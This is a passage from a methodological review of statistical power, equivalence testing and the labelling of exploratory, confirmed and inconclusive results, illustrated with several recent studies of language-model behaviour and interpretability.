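Here r is 695/300, t is about 4.3 and z is 3.02, which gives a predictive power of 97.5%. This is still far too optimistic because the formula allows for random error in the earlier estimate but not for selection. Micheloud and Held suggest correcting for selection by multiplying the estimate by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of one half, predictive power falls to 56%.

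Halving an earlier effect estimate when planning a new study has some empirical support. One project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The replicators first collected enough data for 90% power to detect 75% of the original effect. If the result was not significant, they continued until they had 90% power to detect 50% of it. On average, the original estimates were twice as large as the new ones. Planning on an inflated estimate can leave a small study with too little power. In an example from *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science*, a researcher uses an earlier estimate of 1.34 standard deviations when the true effect is 0.5. She recruits 20 participants for an intended power of 80%, but the actual power is 19%.

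Wang and Song would have needed about 950 held-out figures, nearly their whole sample, for 80% power to confirm an effect of 0.182 points. They could instead have reduced the noise within each cluster by using more notes per figure or collecting several answers to each note rather than one. Either change would have narrowed the interval without any new names.

Low power also inflates the estimates that pass. To pass at the corrected threshold, the held-out estimate had to be at least 0.166. If the true effect is 0.15, every estimate that passes is too large, and the average one is about 0.20. Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than their stated rate.

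### Similar effects with different verdicts

The famous name raised GPT's leadership rating by 0.152 points on the held-out clusters, and the airport meeting raised it by 0.149. Wang and Song confirmed only the meeting's effect, though it was the smaller of the two. Its standard error was about 0.048, compared with 0.055 for the name, so it was 3.1 standard errors from zero, while the name's effect was 2.7.

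The two results therefore give no reason to think that meeting a celebrity affects the ratings more than sharing a celebrity's name. Comparing the effects requires testing the difference between them, which is 0.003 points. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −0.14 to 0.15. The true interval is probably narrower because both effects use the same neutral ratings, but it would still be centred very close to zero.

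The result for the meeting was also fragile. A two-sided bootstrap p-value is usually twice the share of resamples that fall on the wrong side of zero. If Wang and Song calculated theirs this way, two of the 2,000 resamples fell on the wrong side for the meeting and seven for the name. A third such resample for the meeting would have raised its corrected p-value from 0.042 to 0.063. Under the normal approximation, this would happen about one time in three if they repeated the bootstrap on the same data with different random draws.

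Much larger differences in p-values can also be due to chance. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Their estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. The standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.28).

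Researchers often compare two effects by whether each is statistically significant, without testing the difference between them. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes an influential experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game that involved trust (one-sided p = 0.04) but not in one that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* reports that only 29% of the relevant analyses in its survey tested whether a treatment affected the sexes differently. In the rest, researchers most often compared whether the effect was significant in males with whether it was significant in females.

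Sometimes a direct test does find a difference. On the held-out clusters, the famous name raised Gemini's rating by 0.298 points, 0.146 more than it raised GPT's. If the estimates are independent, the uncorrected p-value is about 0.03. But this comparison was unplanned, and GPT had the larger effect in the exploration set.

A failed test is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that, for a result with p = 0.05 in experimental economics, a failed replication of the same size raises the probability that the true effect is close to zero only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. In Wang and Song's study, the failed test counts in favour of an effect, since its uncorrected interval excludes zero.

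### Full-sample estimates with a tick

In the main text, Wang and Song give estimates from all 995 clusters and add a tick if the effect passed the held-out test. This makes little difference for occupation shortcuts, where the full-sample estimate is 17.0 points and the held-out estimate is 16.3. It matters for the leadership effects, where the meeting has an estimate of 0.19 with a tick, although the estimate that passed was 0.149.

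The full-sample estimate for the famous name is 0.216, which is 42% above the held-out estimate. The exploration set contains 30% of the clusters, but its estimate of 0.363 contributes about half of the full-sample figure (0.30 × 0.363 ≈ 0.11). In the abstract, Wang and Song report that famous names raise leadership ratings by 0.22 and 0.28 points in two models, without mentioning that the first effect was not confirmed. They disclose this in the results section, which also has a table of the exploration, held-out and full-sample estimates.

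A missing tick in the main table is ambiguous too. The famous-name effect on GPT's rating has no tick because it failed the held-out test. The meeting also lowered GPT's rating by 0.25 points when the note gave clear information about the applicant, but that effect has no tick because it was not among the ten planned comparisons. Wang and Song could have avoided both problems by printing the held-out estimate for every planned comparison and marking the others as exploratory.

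### Predicted nulls counted as confirmed

Wang and Song state that 29 of their 30 predictions were confirmed. Their results list eleven predicted increases or decreases, ten of which passed. The other 19, all ten for Claude and nine for Gemini, were apparently predictions of no effect. They counted these as confirmed because the tests were not significant.

By this criterion, a study can confirm a prediction of no effect by having low power. Such a prediction would be "confirmed" 62% of the time if the true effect were 0.15 points and had the same standard error as GPT's famous-name effect. GPT's result (p = 0.140) would have counted as confirmation if Wang and Song had predicted no effect.

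Four of the 19 null results could hardly have come out otherwise. Claude and Gemini took no shortcuts under the standard instructions, so the safeguards had nothing to remove.

The predicted nulls also made the correction stricter for the other claims. If the correction had included only the eleven predicted increases and decreases, the famous-name effect would have been tested last, at a threshold of 5%, and would have passed with p = 0.007. The power to confirm a true effect of 0.15 would have been 78% instead of 38%. Wang and Song could not drop the nulls from the correction after seeing the results, but a researcher writing a plan can decide which tests to include.

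### What an equivalence test would add

An equivalence test can support a prediction of no effect. The researcher chooses a margin Δ, the largest effect she would regard as negligible. She runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is below +Δ and one of whether it is above −Δ. If both are significant at 5%, she concludes that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. A small or noisy study has a wide interval and fails the test, so low power no longer makes the prediction easier to confirm.

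In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) showed that the number of null results counted as replicated depends heavily on the criterion. In a large project that repeated cancer experiments, 11 of 15 original null results counted as replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat was significant. When they applied equivalence tests with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only 4 of the 15 passed in both studies. They chose the margin after the fact and acknowledge that this is controversial. Ideally, researchers who know the subject would set it in a preregistered plan.

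Many of Wang and Song's null results would pass easily. For example, Claude took no occupation shortcuts on about 670 held-out figures. If the true difference between famous and synthetic names were one percentage point or more, the chance of seeing no discordant pairs would be at most 0.99⁶⁷⁰, or 0.12%, which is below even Holm's strictest threshold for 30 tests.

The null result for Claude's income ratings is much less secure. The largest held-out estimate for Claude had a magnitude of 0.075, and the full-sample figures suggest that it was the negative effect of the airport meeting on income. The corrected p-value was 1.000, so the uncorrected value was at least 0.053 and the standard error at least 0.039. The 90% interval therefore included a reduction of at least 0.14 income brackets, nearly as large as the increase of 0.145 that Wang and Song confirmed for GPT. An equivalence test with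 a margin of 0.1 brackets would have failed.

A researcher can calculate the power of an equivalence test in advance. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires a margin of about 2.93 standard errors. For GPT's famous-name effect, that margin is 0.16 points on the leadership scale, slightly more than the effect. A margin of 0.1 points would have given only 14% power, so the test would usually have been inconclusive even with 695 held-out clusters.

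## A study that left its second test set unopened because power was low

A researcher who calculates power before a confirmatory test may find that the test would probably fail even if the effect is real, and then has to decide whether to run it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) faced this decision after one held-out test had failed. A second test would have had about 35% power, so Sion never generated the data for it.

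Sion studied whether a language model that answers A also works out where B would have led. The answer alone doesn't show this, so Sion looked for traces of the unchosen option in the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt.

Each item is a small puzzle called a world. The prompt gives rules that connect randomly named states along two branches. One branch begins with action A and the other with action B, both end in rewards, and the model has to choose the better action. Sion recorded the model's activations just before it answered and trained a probe, a small separate model, to pick out the second state on the branch the model was about to reject, from six candidates. The worlds came in pairs that differed only in the rejected branch, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both worlds. Guessing independently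 on each world would get 1/36 of the pairs right, or 2.8%.

### The first hypothesis and the locked test

The first hypothesis, H1, was that the probe would do better than four baselines that could succeed without any information about the rejected branch. The 95% interval for the probe's advantage over each baseline had to lie entirely above zero.

The development data consisted of 300 families of 16 related worlds. After training on 226 families, Sion had 77 usable pairs from the other 74, counting only pairs in which the model chose correctly both times. The best of 136 combinations of probe settings was right on 3.0% of these pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice was right on 15.6%. H1 was therefore very likely to fail, but Sion kept the probe and the criterion unchanged and ran the test on 300 new families. These gave 293 usable pairs from 200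 families, and the probe got six of the pairs right (2.0%).

| Baseline | Accuracy | Probe minus baseline, in points (95% interval) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged prompt embeddings | 0.0% | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.8) | Yes |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.0) | No |
| Text features and the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 (−22.0 to −12.9) | No |
| Elimination using other states | about 2.0% | 0.1 (−1.6 to 2.0) | No |

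H1 was not met. Low power cannot explain this, because the interval for the text baseline lies far below zero. More pairs would only have made the estimate of the probe's disadvantage more precise.

However, the failure does not show that the activations lack the information. Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. A power calculation assumes that the measurement can detect the effect, and this probe probably could not have detected it with any number of pairs.

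### A minimum sample size does not guarantee power

Before the test, Sion set the minimum sample at 180 usable pairs and 100 families. If the sample had fallen short, the result would have counted as "insufficient" instead of as a failure. The sample met both thresholds, and Sion concludes that the test was not underpowered by these criteria.

But the criteria do not include an effect size, so meeting them does not establish power. If the probe and the text baseline succeed independently and the pairs are treated as independent, 293 pairs give 80% power to detect a true advantage of about 10 points. The minimum of 180 pairs would have given 80% power only for an advantage of about 13 points. Even a 10-point advantage would have required the probe to be right on nearly 30% of pairs, ten times its development score.

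*Qistas* treats its minimum sample size and its power calculation separately. Slices from a single domain have 30 to 40 pairs, above the minimum of 25, but *Qistas* reports an interval for them without a test because the power calculation showed that they were too small. The minimum is part of the analysis program, so nobody can waive it while writing up the results.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a language model's scores for manuscripts with peer-review outcomes. In one comparison, the observed gap of 0.07 was below the minimum detectable effect, so the paper similarly reports that the criterion was not met without claiming that the two things compared were equivalent.

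### Why Sion treats the test set as consumed

Sion calls the locked test set "consumed" and rules out using it to select new methods. Any probe improved after the test result is known is partly a response to that result. If Sion had redesigned the probe because of the failure and rerun it on the same 293 pairs, a better score might have reflected features of those particular pairs. The estimate would have been in-sample even if the probe had never trained on them.

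In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) used code to enforce single use of test sets in the later of three studies of neural networks trained on fluid flow. The program loaded a test set only if the frozen evaluation script had called it and the preregistration was unchanged. Modgil also checked later datasets for overlap with the first study, but excluded the retired test data to avoid reading them again.

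*HydroJEV* (2026), a study of cyber-attacks and faults in water networks, has a less restrictive rule, under which a test set used in one round becomes development data for later rounds, and those rounds have new test sets. This protects the next confirmatory claim and wastes less data. Sion's stricter rule prevented 4,800 worlds from being used to improve the probe, but they were cheap to replace, since running the model on the whole test set had cost $0.75 in computing time. With a finite collection of real conversations, the lost data would be much harder to replace.

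### What the follow-up studies could claim

The first follow-up, H1b, used only the development data. The original probe represented each candidate by a fixed embedding of its name. When Sion instead used the model's activations from when it processed the name, accuracy on pairs rose to 68.8%.

The probe could have achieved this apparent success without any information specific to the rejected branch. The puzzle had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, and a control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other was right on 81.8% of pairs. Sion had already written a protocol for a confirmatory test of H1b, but suspended it before generating any test data. A larger sample would not have helped, because the test could not show whether the probe used information specific to the rejected branch or inferred that branch's state by elimination.

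The second follow-up, H1c, removed this shortcut. The rejected branch now had two possible continuations, and the paired worlds differed in which one led to the reward. In the main condition, the activations representing the two candidates were identical in both worlds, so they could not reveal the answer by themselves. Guessing would be right in 50% of worlds.

Sion first planned to count the pairs in which both predictions were right and compare that rate with 25%. But a probe that always switches its answer between the two worlds gets both right half the time by chance. In a simulation of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Before collecting the H1c data, Sion replaced it with a test of accuracy in single worlds, averaged by family, which had a false positive rate close to the intended 2.5%.

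The H1c probe also had to pass a sensitivity check, identifying the first state on the chosen branch. It scored 39.9% in the first round, below the required 80%, so Sion classified the result for the rejected branch as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer of the network, the probe scored 88.6% on 200 new families. It also identified the continuation of the chosen branch with 75.6% accuracy.

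On the same new families, accuracy for the rejected branch was 52.1% (p = 0.18), based on the 141 families with usable pairs. Sion had chosen the layer using the sensitivity check, so there is no reason to think that selection inflated this figure. But the only question Sion had committed in advance to deciding with these families was whether the probe was adequate, so the result for the hypothesis itself was exploratory. Sion could claim that the probe worked on the controls and did not detect the rejected continuation.

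### Reconstructing the power of the second test

Sion considered a new test with about 600 families and estimated its power at "around 0.35" if the true advantage was close to the 0.02 seen in development. The paper does not give the full calculation, but the published figures reproduce the estimate. A one-sided p-value of 0.18 means that the development result was 0.915 standard errors above chance. With n families instead of 200, and the same share of them usable, the same advantage would be 0.915 × √(n/200) standard errors above chance. With a one-sided threshold of 2.5%,

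$$\text{power}(n) \approx \Phi\left(0.915\sqrt{n/200} - 1.96\right)$$

For 600 families, this gives 35% power. For 80% power, the advantage has to be 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 1,900 families, about 1,300 of them usable. The reported 95% interval, 48.0% to 55.7%, implies a slightly smaller standard error than the p-value does. With that standard error, 600 families give 46% power, and 80% power takes about 1,400 families.

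The variance in this calculation comes from the same test on the same kind of families, which makes it more reliable than a guess. The power rule in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) instead used the variation in one condition as an upper limit for the variation in paired differences. The real variation was 7.6 to 35 times as large as that limit, so the rule gave full power for an underpowered study.

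The assumed effect is a bigger problem in Sion's calculation. The estimate of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and any result with p = 0.18 on 200 families would give 35% power on 600 when calculated this way. The table shows how much power depends on the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Power, 200 families | Power, 600 families | Families for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6% | 11% | 8,300 |
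| 52.1% | 15% | 35% | 1,900 |
| 53% | 26% | 62% | 920 |
| 55% | 59% | 96% | 330 |

Whether 600 families were too few therefore depends on the smallest advantage that would matter. The probe beat chance by 25.6 points on the chosen branch. If an advantage below 5 points on the rejected branch would not matter, the test had ample power. It could also have supported a negative conclusion, because an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would have had about 97% power if the probe had no advantage.

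### Whether to run an underpowered test

Sion did not run the test because readers might take a weak preregistered result as a general refutation. That reading would be a mistake. If a reader starts out thinking the true advantage is equally likely to be 2.1 points or zero, a failed test with 600 families should lower their probability of a real advantage only from 50% to 40%. A failed test with 1,900 families should lower it to 17%.

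A pass would have been much more informative, raising the probability of a real advantage to 93%. However, only an estimate of at least 2.6 points could have passed, and one that large would have been inflated. Without the test, the claim remains exploratory, and the best available estimate comes from 141 families.

Medical researchers have debated the same choice. A Danish trial of face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic had enough participants to detect a halving of infections. It found an 18% reduction, with an interval from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase. Fretheim (2021), in *COVID-19*, defends such trials because the realistic alternative in public health is often no trial. Showing a fall in risk from 1.2% to 0.8%, for example, takes 20,000 participants. He argues that small trials should be judged by what they contribute to later reviews, which can pool their results.

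Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2021), in *Much ado about something*, reply that running no trial is often better than running a weak one. A weak trial costs money, asks people to take part for little benefit, and can lead to the mistake that Fretheim himself noticed in a newspaper headline claiming that masks do not protect the wearer. Pooling helps only if other researchers run enough well-designed trials that are similar enough to combine. Haber and colleagues apply this argument only to planning, and say that a completed trial should generally be published whatever the result.

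The case for pooling is stronger in Sion's study than in public health, because the code that generates the worlds is public and other researchers could run nearly identical tests. Pooling three tests of 600 families each would give about 78% power, even though each test alone would fail about two times in three. All three would have to be published, however. *Targeting Next Generations to Change the Common Practice of Underpowered Research* warns that pooling several studies can make the estimate less accurate if nonsignificant results tend to go unpublished.

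Running a test also uses up its data. If 600 families gave a nonsignificant result, Sion could not add 1,300 more and test the total at the same threshold, because the second test would raise the chance of a false positive. A two-stage plan would need a stricter threshold from the start. Using up data is a serious problem when items are scarce, but Sion could generate as many families as the budget allowed.

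### Other options

One compromise is to run the underpowered test without calling it confirmatory. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* started with 20 possible hypotheses for each of six model configurations. Simulations based on development data estimated the power to detect the smallest effect of interest, which was 5 percentage points for most outcomes. These simulations and other screening rules reduced the confirmatory tests from 120 to 45. The study still collected data for the rest and reported them descriptively. Sion could have done the same and published an interval of about ±2.6 points instead of about ±4, without a verdict that readers could mistake for a refutation.

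Sion could also have run a larger test. H1c used five worlds per family, so 1,900 families would have required 9,500 worlds, or about $1.50 at the first locked test's cost per world. The H1c puzzles had more states and probably cost somewhat more, but the whole project had spent only $4.24 of its $6 limit. Sion therefore did not really face Fretheim's choice between a weak trial and no trial. The better objection to a larger test is that a two-point advantage might not be worth confirming.

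A study can also stop because its development results leave nothing to confirm. Chachamovits (2026), in *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, looked for features of a model's activations that would help predict when the model changes its answer. None of 15 versions met the conditions for proceeding to the planned held-out evaluation. The best one improved the AUROC, a measure of how well predictions rank cases, by only 0.0003. But Chachamovits does not claim to have set these conditions before seeing the development results, and they differed from the signed protocol. *HydroJEV* set its condition in advance for one part of the study and generated the final test sets only after meeting it.

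The most promising claim to test next from Sion's study may be a different one. In 25 families that allowed a comparison, the probe was 26 points more accurate on the chosen branch than on the rejected one (interval 12 to 40 points). Sion noticed this difference after seeing the results, and the two conditions were not fully comparable. A new design would have to make them comparable, but it would not need many items. Even if the true difference is half as large, about 60 comparable families would give 80% power.

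## How studies label exploratory, confirmed and inconclusive results

A reader cannot tell from a label such as Sion's "not met" whether the effect was small or the test was weak. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, use one of the more elaborate labelling systems, and their results show that even a careful label can leave out a lot. They ran four preregistered studies of harnesses, which are the prompts, token limits, retry rules and answer parsers around a model whose weights stay fixed. A search program proposes changes to the harness and keeps those that raise the score. Xu and Chen asked whether the gains were real and whether a simple setting would have done as well.

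### Partitions, minimum sizes and status

In the first two studies, Xu and Chen put 40% of the items in a search partition, 20% in a replication partition and 40% in a test partition. The search partition is the exploration set, and the other two are held out. They ran the replication partition first, but the official verdict is based on the test partition.

Xu and Chen required each new benchmark in their third study to have at least 500 search rows, 100 replication rows and 1,000 test rows. Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, had only 977 test rows, so they classified its results as exploratory and gave no verdicts on them. MMLU-Pro, which they carried over from the earlier studies as a control, had 799 test rows and still supplied confirmatory results.

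Like Sion's minimum sample, these minimums are not a power calculation. Many of the hypotheses state that one setting is "not meaningfully worse" than another, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The claim holds if the whole interval for the difference in accuracy lies above −5 points, fails if all of it lies below −5, and is otherwise inconclusive. Suppose the two settings are equally accurate, 20% of the pairs are discordant, and the interval has the 99.58% level that the third study used for these claims. The claim would then hold about 75% of the time with 1,000 independent rows, but only 4% of the time with 100. Under these assumptions, the claim would almost never hold on a benchmark with the minimum replication partition. The two new benchmarks that passed had 744 and 982 replication rows.

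Xu and Chen used a second rule to decide which results were confirmatory. For one hypothesis, they compared each harness with a constant label, meaning the same answer to every question. This comparison shows little if the model already beats the constant label without a harness, so they first ran each model on 200 search rows. The result was confirmatory only if the model gave no more correct answers than the constant label would. On a benchmark of financial sentences, the two models got 111 and 127 rows right against 132 for the constant label, so both qualified. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, they got 160 and 151 right against 123, so those results were descriptive. Of the study's 40 results, 20 were confirmatory, 10 descriptive and 10 exploratory.

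This status records how a result was obtained, and it can change without any change in the evidence. In the fourth study, Xu and Chen had promised to record hashes of the exact prompts before the first replication call, but did not. Under their own rule, this deviation made every result descriptive. When they reran the analysis, all 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of the 12 claims were no longer labelled as having met their criteria.

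### What "replicated" means

Xu and Chen base each verdict on an interval with a Bonferroni correction within a family of related tests. In a family of 13, each interval has a level of 99.62% and extends 2.89 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. They then compare the verdicts from the two held-out partitions, and call a result "replicated" if the verdicts are the same, "not replicated" if they are opposite, and an "inconclusive replication" otherwise.

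For three of the first study's hypotheses, 30 of 31 results counted as replicated and none as "not replicated". But seven of the 30 had verdicts that did not decide the claim. Four were "no gain: not tested", two were "no room" (the problem was too rare in the baseline for the proposed remedy to matter), and one was "inconclusive", which counted as replicated because both partitions gave that verdict.

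A result labelled "no gain" can also be close to significance. In the third study, turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on the financial sentences by 2.6 points, with an adjusted interval from 0.0 to 5.1. The lower bound was not above zero, so the verdict was "no gain: not tested", and it was replicated. The uncorrected p-value must have been close to 0.0125.

Replication also cannot reveal an error that affects both partitions. In the case that prompted these studies, a programming error sent the correct answers to the model with the questions. The harness's gain, which came from questions that the starting settings had left without a readable answer, replicated on new items. The replication did not expose the error because every call to the model contained it. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced defects, the same distortion reappeared in 9 of 20 combinations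 of defect and model, although the design largely guaranteed seven of these. In one of the other two, a faulty rule for the answer key lowered measured accuracy by 14.5 points on the replication partition and 14.8 on the test partition.

### A comparison that was inconclusive on the smaller partition

The only inconclusive replication among the 31 results came from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The claim was that turning off the model's reasoning is not meaningfully worse than a "rescue", in which the model reasons for up to 512 tokens and, if it reaches that limit, answers again with reasoning turned off.

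| | Test | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 527 | 264 |
| Accuracy with reasoning off | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy with the rescue | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Difference | −8.9 points | −7.2 points |
| Adjusted interval | −12.9 to −5.3 | about −12.6 to −1.8 |
| Verdict | fails | inconclusive |

The replication interval in the table is an estimate. The test interval implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, which rises to about 1.9 with half as many items.

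The smaller size of the replication partition was enough on its own to change the verdict. If the replication estimate had been exactly −8.9 points, its interval would have reached about −3.5 and the verdict would still have been inconclusive. The true loss of accuracy has to be about 10 points on the test partition and 12 on the replication partition to give an 80% chance of the verdict "fails". If the true loss is 8.9 points, the chance is about 53% on the test partition and 21% on the replication partition. The multiplicity correction did not change the verdict, since an ordinary 95% interval on the replication partition would also have included −5.

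The label also hides strong evidence of a difference. The replication estimate is nearly four standard errors from zero, which leaves open only whether the loss exceeds 5 points. Xu and Chen also pooled the two partitions, and the verdict was still "fails".

Another inconclusive replication, in the third study, tested the claim that turning off reasoning in SmolLM3-3B on BoolQ helps mainly on questions that the model otherwise leaves without a readable answer. The statistic for this claim was about 2.1 points on the test partition, with a lower bound of 0.5. On the replication partition, the interval ran from −2.7 to 2.4. Power was low, as in the GSM8K case, at roughly 30% for a true value of 2.1, but here the estimate was also close to zero. The label alone does not distinguish the two cases.

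The smaller partition can also produce the more conclusive result. On the 799 MMLU-Pro test items, a different model scored 0.8 points lower with reasoning turned off than with a harness found by the search. The interval ran from −5.1 to 3.5, so the result was inconclusive by a tenth of a point. On the 399 replication items, the model scored 3.5 points higher with reasoning turned off, and the claim held. If the two settings are equally accurate, the claim had about a 68% chance of holding on the test partition and 30% on the replication partition, so chance easily explains the reversal.

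### Comparisons that are zero by construction

In 4 of the third study's 16 searches, no proposed harness scored better than the starting one on the validation items, so the program returned the starting harness, which was identical to the setting with reasoning turned off. The planned comparison was therefore between a setting and itself, and the difference was exactly zero on both partitions, with an interval from zero to zero. Since zero is above −5, the claim held on both the test and replication partitions and was labelled "replicated", as it would have been even with a single item in each.

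Xu and Chen mark these results with a star and call them trivial. The claim held in 7 of 12 confirmatory comparisons, but four of those seven are starred. Two of the four used the same text for the same model and benchmark, so they are one measurement counted twice.

A zero difference can also be a finding if a difference was possible. For one model in the first study, turning off reasoning could have changed the outcomes on GSM8K but changed none of the 527. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of such items whose outcome would change is about 0.6%. The results show this kind of zero and the kind where no change was possible in the same way, as 0.000 with an interval from 0.000 to 0.000.

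The trivial comparisons also made the correction stricter for the others, as the predicted nulls did in Wang and Song's study. Xu and Chen knew which harnesses were unchanged before they ran any held-out item, so their plan could have dropped those comparisons from the family without biasing the remaining tests. With eight tests instead of twelve, the lower bound for the MMLU-Pro comparison would have been about −4.9 rather than −5.1, and the claim would have held.

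### Claims fixed on development data and checked once

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each prediction method on a development pool and fixed their claims before evaluating the frozen test split once. Their main table reports test-split correlations between predicted and measured rates but does not label each result as confirmed or inconclusive.

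A correlation's noise ceiling is the value a perfect predictor would reach, given the random error in the measured rates. If the ceiling is 0.5, a correlation of 0.25 is half of what any method could achieve. Blandfort and Pawar left out combinations of model and evaluation where the measurements were too noisy to rank conditions meaningfully. When models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behaviour, the average correlation was 0.24, and the median was 27% of the ceiling. Noise in the measured behaviour therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall.

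They also estimated how much of the measurable variation is specific to each model. If r is a model's correlation with the average behaviour of the other models and c is the noise ceiling, this share is 1 − (r/c)². The share was about 4% for a test of general capability and up to about 97% for tests of whether AI agents follow policies. Failing to find self-knowledge is therefore much less informative on the capability test, because a model has almost nothing specific to itself to predict.

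With these figures, a reader can largely tell a weak prediction from a noisy measurement, but comparisons between methods still need intervals because the ceiling does not account for the limited number of models and evaluations. For example, models given their own past results predicted their own behaviour less well than an outside model given the same results. The difference in correlation was −0.10 (interval −0.19 to −0.02), which rules out a large advantage for self-knowledge in this setting.

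### Separate labels for status and verdict

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) looks for intermediate values in a model's internal state while it solves a problem, and gives each analysis a status as well as a verdict. The text marks which analyses were exploratory or post hoc and which relied on pilots, and an appendix lists the status of each one.

In one test, Shalev Merin replaces the part of the state that may hold the value with the same part from another problem, and checks whether the answer changes to match. The value is labelled "USED" if this replacement works at least 10 percentage points more often than a random one and the interval for the gain lies above zero. It is "NOT-USED" if the interval's upper bound is below 2 points, and "UNCLEAR" in between. A test is "UNSCORABLE" if the model solves too few of the problems or if a positive control, where the answer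 is known, fails. One planned control was unscorable because the model's accuracy was 78%, below the required 80%. The paper discloses that another model replaced this one after that result was known.

The label "UNCLEAR" covers both small effects and weak tests. In one arithmetic experiment, the replacement changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. If this test used 1,000 independent pairs, as the main validation tests did, the interval for the gain would run from about 2.5 to 5 points. That interval lies entirely between the two thresholds, so the gain would be labelled "UNCLEAR" despite being well measured. A gain with an interval from −5 to 15 points would get the same label because the test was too imprecise to show whether the effect was large or small.

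Shalev Merin validated each test by measuring its power on cases with known answers. In five small models trained to use a hidden value, one form of the replacement test detected the value every time, even when the signal was very weak. Another form detected it in only three of the five models with the signal at full strength, so a negative result from that form is weak evidence that a value is unused. Of the four studies, this one gives the most direct evidence about whether a test could have found an effect.

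### Counting the models in which a prediction held

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which a reader first takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted". The abandoned reading affects the text a model produces next. Ding developed the analysis on 93 groups of sentences and tested two predictions on 48 held-out groups. The first was that the effect would be larger when the model assigned a higher probability to an object after the first verb, and it held in 6 of 15 models. The second was that the effect would be smaller when the model assigned a lower probability to the second verb, and it held in 9.

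These counts could reflect either a small effect or a weak test. In the exploration set, the relation with surprise had a median t-statistic of 2.8 in the predicted direction. With 48 groups instead of 93, the same relation would have an average t-statistic of about 2.0, which gives 52% power at the 5% level. If a prediction counted as holding only when it was significant, about 8 of 15 models should pass even if the relation is as strong as it first appeared. A count of nine is therefore consistent with the original relation, and six could easily result from a slightly weaker one. The models also processed the same sentences, so their results are not independent.

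Ding gives an estimate and interval of the main effect for every model, which is much more informative. The effects below are changes in log-odds.

| Model | Exploration | Held-out (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.98 | 0.28 (−0.08 to 0.61) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.30) |

A count of significant results would include Gemma and leave out Qwen, although Qwen's estimate is larger. The intervals show that Gemma's effect is small and fairly precisely estimated, while Qwen's could be zero or twice Gemma's estimate. The median effect across models fell from 0.80 in the exploration set to 0.36 in the held-out set, but it was 1.05 on a third set of sentences. The held-out sentences came from different sources, which could explain some or all of the drop, so it can't be attributed simply to overfitting.

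### Surveys of reporting practice

Unclear labels are common outside AI too. Lange and colleagues (2025) surveyed 115 biostatistics articles to see whether they distinguished exploratory from confirmatory research. They argue that most studies evaluating statistical methods are essentially exploratory, even when presented as confirmatory, and recommend that researchers state where a study falls between the two.

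Research on self-improving AI systems has a related gap. Xu and Chen cite a 2026 survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, in which only 22% of the 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving had audited two or more runs of the full improvement loop. A single run cannot show how much the result varies.

### A table row that keeps the evidence together

A researcher can report a result's status, verdict and evidence in a single row. In the example with 100 prompts, suppose she explored on 20 and preregistered one test on the other 80, with 10 points as the smallest increase that would matter. On six of the 20 exploration prompts, the model endorses a false claim only with the added sentence, and on one it does so only without it. On the 80 held-out prompts, those counts are 12 and 4, and the model endorses false claims in both conditions on another two.

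| Claim and status | In-sample, n = 20 | Held-out, n = 80 (95% interval) | Full-sample, n = 100 | Held-out events, without → with | Held-out discordant pairs | Planned power for 10 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence increases endorsements; preregistered, one test | +25 points | +10 points (−1 to 17), p = 0.077 | +13 points | 6 → 14 | 12 up, 4 down | 44% | Inconclusive |

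The interval comes from the exact 95% limits for a 12-to-4 split, multiplied by the share of discordant pairs, so it agrees with the exact McNemar test. The planned power assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant, and the researcher must calculate it before opening the confirmation set.

Each figure prevents a different mistake. The full-sample result would have been significant (18 pairs against 5, p = 0.011), but the in-sample column shows how much of it comes from the prompts that suggested the claim. The event counts would show if the baseline was too low for a reduction to be detected. A comparison of a setting with itself would have no discordant pairs, and she could explain this in the status column.

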